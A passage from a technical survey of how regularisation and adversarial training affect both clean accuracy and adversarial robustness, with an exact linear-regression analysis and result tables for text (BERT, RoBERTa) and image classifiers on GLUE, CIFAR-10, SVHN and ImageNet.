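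On GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of the BERT-base model from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The table shows five of the tasks, with BERT scores from test data and RoBERTa scores from development data. The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
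|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 84.8 → 83.5 | 90.7 → 91.4 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 52.1 → 54.5 | 67.6 → 71.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 93.5 → 93.6 | 96.6 → 96.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 92.2 → 92.6 |
| MNLI (logical implication) | 393,000 | 84.6 → 85.7 | 90.2 → 90.6 |

Most of the gains are small but consistent, and FreeLB's RoBERTa scores are medians of five runs. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the embedding space, where the loss rose less around each input after FreeLB training than after PGD training. They call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text because it can make changes that no edit could, but this holds only if its perturbations can be large enough to cover the edits. Replacing a word may move its embedding further than the small perturbations used in training, so robustness to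 embedding perturbations does not guarantee robustness to altered text.

Training on examples with changed words offers more direct evidence about robustness to altered text. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) paraphrased words and sentences in 20% of the training examples to mislead a classifier, then added the results to the training set with the correct labels. In almost every case, the retrained classifier was more accurate on ordinary text and harder to fool. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) generated new attacks at every training step instead of once, which significantly improved robustness to altered text on three data sets. Random word changes also worked surprisingly well, and training with them was about ten times faster.

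### Why language tasks gain more readily

Zhu and colleagues contrast their gains with the losses in image networks, where clean accuracy falls by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete nature of text. An adversarial sentence may contain a typing error that a person could really make, so learning from it helps with future sentences, but no camera produces an adversarial pixel pattern. This explanation is plausible for training on discrete changes to text, but it can't explain FreeLB's gains, because its perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

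Scarce data is another possible reason, since fine-tuning sets are often small and large language models can easily overfit them. The GLUE results only partly support this. CoLA, with 8,500 examples, had the largest gain in the table for both models. But BERT-base lost accuracy on MRPC, the smallest set, and gained more than a point on MNLI, the largest.

Perturbing an internal representation instead of the raw input may also produce the benefit. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) perturbed the outputs of an image classifier's inner layers, using gradients saved from the previous batch. In a small network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while the fast gradient sign method raised it to 40.5%. The fast gradient sign method made the network less sensitive in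 every direction and slightly more robust, while the layerwise method mainly suppressed directions that carried little information. However, this was a toy network trained without data augmentation, so it was especially likely to overfit.

Much of the contrast may reflect researchers' different goals. The CIFAR-10 network that lost so much clean accuracy had trained only on adversarial images, at a budget of 8/255 chosen for robustness. Zhu and colleagues wanted accuracy and had no such budget to meet. When Xie and colleagues chose the attack strength for clean accuracy and trained on clean images as well as adversarial ones, image networks also gained accuracy, by amounts similar to those on many GLUE tasks.

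## How the strength of regularisation changes the result

Many of the experiments that seem to contradict each other used different regularisation strengths. Finlay and colleagues, for instance, found that a gradient penalty improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its weight was 0.01 and reduced it when the weight was 0.1. Each setting gives one point on a curve of accuracy against regularisation strength, and the dispute is about the shape of that curve when the strength is near zero. For linear regression, the whole curve can be calculated.

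### A model with an exact solution

Suppose an input x has many independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and its target is y = θ·x plus noise of variance σ². A learner estimates the weights from a finite sample and gets θ + e, where the error e has mean zero. Let v be the variance of e summed over all the weights. The regulariser then shrinks every weight by the same factor:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta + e}{1+\lambda}$$

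Ridge regression, the linear form of weight decay, does exactly this when the features are uncorrelated in the training sample.

The clean risk R is the mean squared error on new inputs. An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can move a prediction by at most εN, where N is the length of the weight vector, and it always moves the prediction away from the target. An error of r therefore becomes |r| + εN. Since r is normally distributed with variance R, the average of |r| is √(2R/π), which gives

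$$\text{robust risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(|r| + \epsilon N)^2\big] = R + 2\epsilon N\sqrt{2R/\pi} + \epsilon^2N^2 .$$

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the same exact formula, in which robust risk rises with both the clean risk and the length of the weights. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives a rougher rule, that robust risk lies between R + ε²N² and twice that amount, which doesn't require normally distributed errors.

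If θ has length 1, the two quantities are

$$R = \sigma^2 + \frac{\lambda^2 + v}{(1+\lambda)^2}, \qquad N^2 = \frac{1+v}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

These are averages over training samples, and with many features the values for a single sample are close to the averages. The table uses v = 0.25, σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

| λ | Clean risk | Length of weights | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
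| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

The slope of the clean risk is 2(λ − v)/(1 + λ)³, so the clean risk falls until λ equals v, which is 0.25 here, and then rises. The weights shrink as λ increases, so both risks fall up to λ = 0.25. At that point the clean risk is flat but the weights are still shrinking, so the robust risk keeps falling as the clean risk starts to rise. This trade-off lasts until λ is about 0.84. Beyond that, shrinkage removes so much of the signal that both risks increase.

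Clean risk stays below its unregularised value until λ reaches 2v/(1 − v), or 0.67 here. A model with λ = 0.5 therefore has lower clean risk than one with no regularisation, and its robust risk is lower too, even though increasing λ further would reduce robust risk but raise clean risk. At λ = 0.67, clean risk equals its unregularised value, while robust risk is about a third lower.

The range of λ over which robustness and accuracy trade off depends on the attack budget ε. With ε = 0.1, the best λ for robust risk is about 0.32, close to the best value for clean risk, 0.25. With ε above about 1.07, robust risk keeps falling as λ increases, and the best defence is to set every weight to zero. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) finds that zero weights are also best in a version of the problem without estimation error or label noise, at budgets above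 √(π/2), or about 1.25.

### Why more data removes the joint gain

The range of λ in which both risks improve has width v, so it shrinks to zero as the estimates become exact. The next table keeps σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

| Estimation variance v | Both improve | Trade-off | Both worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.84 | above 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.35 | above 0.35 |
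| 0 | never | 0 to 0.23 | above 0.23 |

The largest possible reduction in clean risk is v²/(1 + v), which shrinks even faster than the range as v falls. For ordinary least squares with n examples and d features, v is σ²d/(n − d − 1). A v of 0.25 corresponds to only about 1.4 examples per weight. With ten examples per weight, v is about 0.011 and regularisation can reduce the clean risk by only about 0.0001. Under this model, clean gains are therefore small unless there are very few examples per weight. The robust gain does not vanish in the same way, because it comes mainly from shorter weights.

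When the estimates are exact, any shrinkage increases clean risk. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's group proved that, for inputs of this kind, the predictor that minimises any weighted sum of the two risks is θ shrunk by a constant factor.

Javanmard and colleagues also calculated how adversarial training affects clean risk when data is finite. With fewer examples than weights, clean risk fell as the perturbations used in training grew from zero to a moderate size. With ten examples per weight, clean risk was almost flat at first and then rose. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when images were scarce.

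### The best strength for each goal

One objection to this model is that its adversary can push an input along θ, which changes the correct answer. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) excludes such perturbations. It studies ridge regression with more features than examples and no noise in the targets, and its adversary can move an input only at right angles to θ. A learner that knows θ exactly therefore faces no trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

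In linear regression without label noise, clean risk is lowest as the regularisation strength λ approaches zero, while robust risk is lowest at a strictly positive λ, which grows with the number of features per training example. The learned weights contain two kinds of error: too little weight along the true weight vector θ, and stray weight at right angles to it. Both add equally to clean risk, but an adversary can exploit only the stray weight. Increasing λ removes stray weight faster than it reduces the useful weight, which can lower robust risk but not clean risk. With two features per training example and ε = 0.4, raising λ from near zero to 0.2 lowers predicted robust risk from 0.766 to 0.746 and raises predicted clean risk from 0.500 to 0.517.

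Scarce data alone is not enough for regularisation to improve both robustness and accuracy, though the simpler model might suggest that it is. Donhauser and colleagues' learner has too few examples to determine θ, yet no ridge penalty improves its clean risk, because the penalty corrects weights that noise has made too large and their targets have no noise. With noisy targets, the best λ for clean risk becomes positive again.

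Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, examined a two-stage method similar to robust self-training. Ridge regression on 50 labelled examples with 200 features produces a first model, which then labels unlimited new inputs for adversarial training. The best λ for the first stage depended on the attack that the final model had to withstand:

| Attack budget | Best λ in the first stage |
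|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 |
| 0.3 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | about 3 |
| 0.7 | extremely large |

A first model chosen for the highest accuracy on clean inputs is not the best teacher for a robust model. Tuning λ on clean validation data, as is usual, will therefore give a value too small for robustness.

The form of the penalty also matters more as the perturbation budget increases. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the best penalty often uses the dual norm of the attack, which also appears in the gradient penalty for a one-step adversary. As the perturbations grow, the best choice can shift smoothly from an ℓ2 penalty to an ℓ1 penalty. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines how quickly ridge regression improves with more data. In its setting, a penalty strength λ large enough to keep adversarial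 risk stable slows the decline in clean risk, so no single λ is best for both.

### Where deep classifiers differ

Uniform shrinkage explains all the linear regression results in the first table, but in a linear classifier it only rescales the scores, which leaves clean and robust accuracy unchanged. A regulariser can affect the classifier's accuracy only by changing the relative weights it gives to features.

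Deep networks learn their own features, so a penalty can change both which features they detect and how much weight they give them. A strong penalty can prevent a small network from fitting its training data, a failure that does not occur in a model that only rescales finished estimates. If the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues argue, robustness and accuracy need not trade off over some range of penalty strengths.

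For these reasons, the values 0.25 and 0.84 give no information about CIFAR-10. Judging by the model, though, a useful sweep needs to include several strengths close to zero and hold the test budget fixed while the training strength varies. Few published sweeps do both.

### Sweeps of the training budget

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks at several perturbation budgets and also tried a half-and-half version, in which each batch contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Their standard networks had 99.31% clean accuracy on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table list clean accuracy first.

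| Data and norm | Budget | Standard, robust | Half and half | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 29.45% | 99.43% / 95.29% | 99.36% / 95.05% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 0.05% | 99.22% / 90.79% | 98.99% / 92.86% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.00% | 99.17% / 89.51% | 97.37% / 89.92% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 94.67% | 99.35% / 97.60% | 99.41% / 97.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 56.42% | 99.29% / 87.71% | 99.24% / 88.59% |
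| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2.5 | 46.36% | 99.12% / 60.27% | 97.79% / 63.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.08% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 45.60% | 92.04% / 83.94% | 91.77% / 84.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 80/255 | 8.80% | 88.95% / 67.29% | 88.38% / 68.69% |
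| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 320/255 | 3.30% | 81.74% / 34.45% | 75.75% / 39.76% |

On MNIST, the weakest budgets improved both clean and robust accuracy in both norms. The gains in clean accuracy were between 4 and 12 images out of 10,000, so chance could explain them. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell at every budget, but the loss was small at the weakest one. With half-and-half training at an ℓ2 budget of 20/255, the network misclassified 16 more clean images than with standard training, and its robust accuracy was 38 percentage points higher.

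Mixing clean images into adversarial training has mostly the same effect as weakening the regularisation. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by more than four.

The test budget in this table changes with the training budget, so robust accuracies in different rows aren't directly comparable. A network in the third row faced a far stronger attack than one in the first. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* tests every network at every budget, which avoids this problem. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with ℓ∞ budgets.

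| Training budget | Clean | Test at 1/255 | Test at 2/255 | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The table shows two of the linear model's three ranges. For an attack of 1/255, moving from standard training to a training budget of 1/255 lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it on attacked ones, and every further increase lowers both. For an attack of 8/255, the trade-off continues through the last row of the table. The same training budget can therefore be too large for one attack and too small for another.

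The sweeps show no range in which clean and robust accuracy both improve, but they may be too coarse to find one. Finlay and colleagues improved clean accuracy with a gradient penalty that, to first order, approximates training against an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.01. The smallest ℓ2 budget that Tsipras and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 is about 0.08, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.22. Both sweeps therefore start well above the strength at which Finlay's network improved.

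A sweep on text comes closer to the full pattern. *Towards One-for-All Robustness* also trained a BERT classifier on news articles against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Here the budget is the maximum difference allowed between the two words' embeddings.

| Training threshold | Clean | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 7.0% |
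| 0.3 | 94.5% | 87.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | 87.1% | 14.7% |
| 0.7 | 93.4% | 85.3% | 17.2% |
| 0.9 | 93.1% | 83.9% | 23.3% |

Compared with standard training, a training threshold of 0.3 raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy against the weak attack by five points. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 lowered both compared with 0.5. There are no figures for the variation between runs, which matters most for the clean gain because it is smaller than the robust gain and the decline at higher thresholds.

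Training with a perturbation budget well above the usual one for images can also lower both clean and robust accuracy. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, raised the training budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 for four methods. With ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 48.58% to 46.21%. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 80.53% to 75.30%, and accuracy under the same attack fell from 49.42% to 35.12%.

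Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to perturbations that start to alter what a person sees. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, while the training label is still "frog". This can't fully explain the results for TRADES, whose accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 also fell, from 19.27% to 10.10%, even though it was now trained at that limit. Ordinary adversarial training improved on the same test, from 15.77% to 26.73%. Both methods used the same data and perturbation limit, so the training method must be responsible for the difference.

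### One network for many budgets

Each row of the ResNet-18 table represents a separate network. *Towards One-for-All Robustness* proposes a single network that takes the budget as an extra input. A small module, which adds 4.6% to the number of weights, turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each internal channel. During training, each attack uses a random budget, and clean images are drawn more often.

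With the budget input set to match each test, this network scored 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255. The specialist for clean images scored 95.09% on them, and the adversarially trained specialist scored 43.10% at 8/255. Results with a fixed setting are more informative, however, because an attacker's budget isn't known in advance. With the input fixed at 8/255, the network reached 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy, better on both measures than the adversarially trained specialist's 84.07% and 43.10%. Random budgets without the budget input raised clean accuracy to 87.59% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 39.21%.

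This improves both accuracy and robustness over adversarial training, not over standard training, and the improvement did not occur on every data set. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a WideResNet of this kind scored 21.82% at 8/255, while the specialist scored 39.61%.

### Penalty weight and network capacity

A regularisation strength that is mild for one network can be severe for another. Yang and colleagues varied β, the weight of the penalty in TRADES, for two networks on MNIST and on two other data sets. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at each data set's usual perturbation budget.

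| β | MNIST, small network | MNIST, larger network | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.20% / 59.83% | 99.51% / 86.01% | 93.81% / 0.00% | 93.47% / 7.89% |
| 1 | 99.26% / 96.60% | 99.58% / 98.10% | 84.96% / 43.66% | 92.27% / 79.90% |
| 3 | 98.96% / 96.66% | 99.57% / 98.54% | 85.55% / 46.63% | 90.75% / 82.28% |
| 6 | 97.54% / 93.68% | 99.59% / 98.73% | 84.46% / 48.58% | 88.92% / 82.13% |

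The small MNIST network followed the same sequence as the linear model. At β = 1, both clean and robust accuracy rose, although the network classified only six more clean images correctly. At β = 3, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy barely changed. At β = 6, both were lower than at β = 3. The larger network had no such decline, and all three penalised versions were more accurate than the standard network on both measures.

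Training accuracy helps to explain the difference. Between β = 1 and β = 6, it fell from 99.81% to 97.50% in the small network but only from 99.96% to 99.61% in the larger one. The small network could not both fit the digits and satisfy the penalty. Its output became steadily smoother, with the estimated rate of change falling from 9.69 at β = 1 to 2.87 at β = 6, but the network became less robust because it was wrong more often.

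On CIFAR-10, raising the regularisation strength β from 1 to 3 improved both clean and robust accuracy, but the standard network was still more than eight percentage points more accurate on clean images.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a finer sweep on CIFAR-10 with depth-34 WideResNets of three widths. They trained each network three times and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

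| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26% / 47.81% | 84.44% / 54.45% | 84.90% / 54.18% |
| 9 | 73.78% / 48.01% | 82.77% / 55.34% | 84.13% / 55.29% |
| 12 | 72.29% / 47.87% | 81.59% / 55.61% | 83.59% / 55.98% |
| 18 | 70.13% / 47.02% | 79.97% / 55.43% | 82.21% / 56.43% |
| 21 | 68.95% / 46.26% | 79.25% / 55.31% | 81.74% / 56.07% |

The β that gave the highest robust accuracy rose with width, from 9 to 12 to 18. Robust accuracy fell past that point, but the peaks are shallow, especially at width 5, where it varied by only about a quarter of a point between β = 9 and β = 21. Clean accuracy fell over the whole range of β, so someone who cared about both would probably choose a β well below the peak.

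Wu and colleagues explain the peak by splitting robust accuracy into two requirements. A network must classify the clean image correctly, and no perturbation within the budget may change its prediction. They call the share of images that meet the second requirement *perturbation stability*. In the narrowest network, raising β from 9 to 21 increased stability from 71.92% to 75.17% but reduced clean accuracy from 73.78% to 68.95%. Some of the added stability was on images that the network misclassified, which do not count towards robust accuracy.

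Wider networks were less stable at the same β, which is why they needed a stronger penalty. Wu and colleagues support this with a theorem that the gradient of the loss is at most proportional to the square root of the width. In their measurements during training, wider networks generally did have larger gradients, which the theorem alone can't prove because it only gives an upper limit.

Large networks do not necessarily lose less clean accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness* trained a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 at the same budgets. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each network lost compared with standard training.

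| Data set | ResNet-18, 1/255 | WideResNet, 1/255 | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WideResNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 11.02 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.59 | 3.84 | 19.80 | 18.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.76 | 8.90 | 10.02 |

The larger network lost less standard accuracy than the ResNet-18 on both CIFAR data sets but more on Tiny ImageNet. There, the ResNet-18 lost only 0.17 points while its accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.29% to 52.95%, the closest any of these image networks came to gaining robustness without losing standard accuracy. One possible reason is that the small network had a lot of room for improvement on Tiny ImageNet, where its standard accuracy was only 60.40%. However, CIFAR-100 is also difficult, and the loss there was much larger.

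The details of a network's architecture can matter more than its size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.78 points, to 59.28%, with batch normalisation, but by only 2.00 points, to 74.06%, in a version without it that rescales the weights instead of the features. This version was also more robust, with 23.56% accuracy under PGD compared with 13.57%.

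## Regularising a network that is already adversarially trained

Most of the joint gains in robustness and accuracy in recent papers are measured against an adversarially trained network. Such a network leaves obvious room for improvement, because it is far more accurate under attack on its training images than on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. In standard training, test accuracy tends to keep improving, so researchers usually train for as long as they can. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.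 Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting* and found it on every data set they tried.

| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

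The best figures are slightly inflated because they are the highest values on the test set itself, but that can't explain drops this large.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images during training. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES train to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. A new method can therefore seem several points better than an old one just because its developers stopped training earlier.

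Rice and colleagues also tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, cutout, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. None of these did better than early stopping alone, and combining them with early stopping added little. Only training with extra unlabelled images produced some networks that were more robust than those from early stopping alone, although test results varied widely between passes through the data. Changing the size of the network or the learning-rate schedule did not prevent the overfitting either.

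This is evidence against the idea that any moderate regulariser will help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) points out that clean accuracy stays stable while robust accuracy declines. Early stopping mostly recovers the lost robustness.

### Dropout

Yang and colleagues, who had measured the distances between image classes, tested dropout, a regulariser that Rice and colleagues had not tried. They added it to several training methods, switching off half the units at each step on SVHN and a fifth on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at about 8/255. Their version of robust self-training uses only labelled images and combines the clean and adversarial losses.

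| Data set and training | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 95.85% / 2.66% | 96.66% / 1.52% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% / 54.17% | 93.05% / 57.90% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.39% / 51.39% | 95.19% / 55.22% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85% / 54.37% | 94.10% / 62.41% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% / 58.12% | 93.46% / 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.81% / 0.00% | 93.87% / 0.00% |
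| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% / 43.51% | 85.20% / 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.87% / 41.75% | 85.49% / 40.24% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% / 48.58% | 84.69% / 52.32% |

On SVHN, dropout improved both clean and robust accuracy for every robust method. With TRADES at β = 3, clean accuracy rose by 2.25 points and robust accuracy by eight. With standard training, dropout also raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. Dropout therefore helps a network trained to be robust on its training images stay robust on new ones, but it does not make a network robust by itself.

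The training figures fit this explanation. For TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN, dropout lowered robust accuracy on the training images from about 88% to 70% but raised it on the test images from 54% to 62%. Dropout also made the network's output smoother, halving its estimated rate of change.

On CIFAR-10, only TRADES improved in both clean accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training and robust self-training gained clean accuracy but lost some robustness, and their outputs became less smooth. The gap between training and test accuracy can narrow without any improvement in test accuracy. For robust self-training, the gap in robust accuracy shrank from 43.5 to 33.1 points, but only because training accuracy fell by about 12 points while test accuracy fell by less.

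Early stopping might have achieved much of the same gain in robust accuracy. Without dropout, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained SVHN network scored 54.17%, almost exactly what Rice and colleagues' network scored at the end of training. Dropout raised this to 57.90%, about halfway to the 61.0% that Rice and colleagues' network reached at its best point in training. The two groups' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the network without dropout was badly overfitted.

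### Decaying, averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight decay, one of several common methods that act on the weights, is already part of most training recipes, so the practical choice is how much to use and which parameters to apply it to. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) compared decay on all the parameters with decay on only some of them. Exempting some parameters caused overfitting, so they compensated by doubling the number of attack steps in training from 10 to 20. The two set-ups then gave nearly the same results, 83.25% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy against 83.62% and 51.78%. Because the number of attack steps also changed, the experiment can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

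*Weight averaging* keeps a running average of the weights alongside the network in training. A typical update is

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta,$$

which averages over roughly the last thousand steps and smooths out the fluctuations between them. *Adversarial weight perturbation* attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

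Here v is a small change to the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out that such a change affects every example, whereas an image perturbation targets only one. Training against both favours a *flat* solution, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A gradient penalty instead encourages smoothness with respect to changes in the image.

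Flatness of the loss is a common feature of methods that reduce robust overfitting, according to *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), but it does not ensure the highest test robustness. In the 2020 experiments on weight perturbation, the early-stopped network had the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness. Its test robustness was still not the highest, because it had not learned to resist attacks well enough on its training images.

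The effect on clean accuracy varies. Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on robust alignment lists CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Weight averaging gave 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy, and weight perturbation gave 81.11% and 50.09%. Their own adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 82.92% and 46.74%. Compared with that similar network, averaging improved both accuracies, while perturbation raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, however, weight perturbation beat ordinary adversarial training on both, with 85.57% and 53.90% against 85.17% and 51.69%, according to figures collected in *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

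### Softer labels

Lee and colleagues traced robust overfitting to the network memorising hard images. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so those images evidently contain useful information. Lee and colleagues therefore kept them and used a version of label smoothing that makes each label less certain in proportion to how often the network has misclassified the clean image so far.

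This gave 87.13% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy, a gain of more than two points in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Across four data sets and two training methods at 8/255, robust accuracy rose in all eight cases, but clean accuracy rose in only three, once by just 0.07 points. The clearest joint gain was for TRADES on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%.

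The benefit for robustness was smaller with weaker adversaries. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it fell from 2.2 points at a budget of 8/255 to 1.5 points at 2/255, which fits the earlier finding that weak adversaries cause less memorising. The measured benefit depended even more on the attack used for testing. On SVHN, softer labels seemed to add almost 24 points of robust accuracy under PGD, but only about seven under the stronger adaptive auto attack.

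A second network can also supply soft labels. Takahashi and colleagues trained a small student network to match a standard teacher's predictions on clean images and a robust teacher's predictions on attacked ones. When the student also matched both teachers' internal features, its clean accuracy was 84.02%, compared with 83.25% using the robust teacher alone, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.89%, compared with 51.81%. The difference under AutoAttack amounts to eight test images, so in practice only clean accuracy improved. Very small students became less robust with two teachers than with one, perhaps because they were too small to learn from two such different teachers.

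### Pulling attacked images towards clean ones

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, examined why penalties like the one in TRADES reduce clean accuracy. They began with a loss that combines the error on clean images, the error on attacked images, and the distance between the network's internal representations of a clean image (z) and its attacked version (z′).

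The network can shrink the distance by moving z′ towards z, which repairs the damage the attack did, or by moving z towards z′, which makes the clean representation more like the corrupted one. The ordinary penalty does both. Waseda and colleagues found that the gradient of the penalty opposed the gradient of the classification loss for more than 40% of the weights, and that the pull of z towards z′ caused most of this conflict. They removed that pull by treating z as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty moves only z′.

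That fix alone did not reliably help. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and its robust accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Combining it with separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images, as in AdvProp, raised clean accuracy to 85.51% and robust accuracy to 49.30%.

Unlike AdvProp, Waseda and colleagues' method keeps the normalisation layers for attacked images after training and uses them for both clean and attacked images. Switching the trained network to the layers for clean images raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but cut accuracy under PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. All the other weights were the same, so the normalisation layers strongly affect the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

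The complete method also applies the penalty at several layers and steadies training with a small module that predicts z from z′. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row is the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues, who kept the most robust checkpoint.
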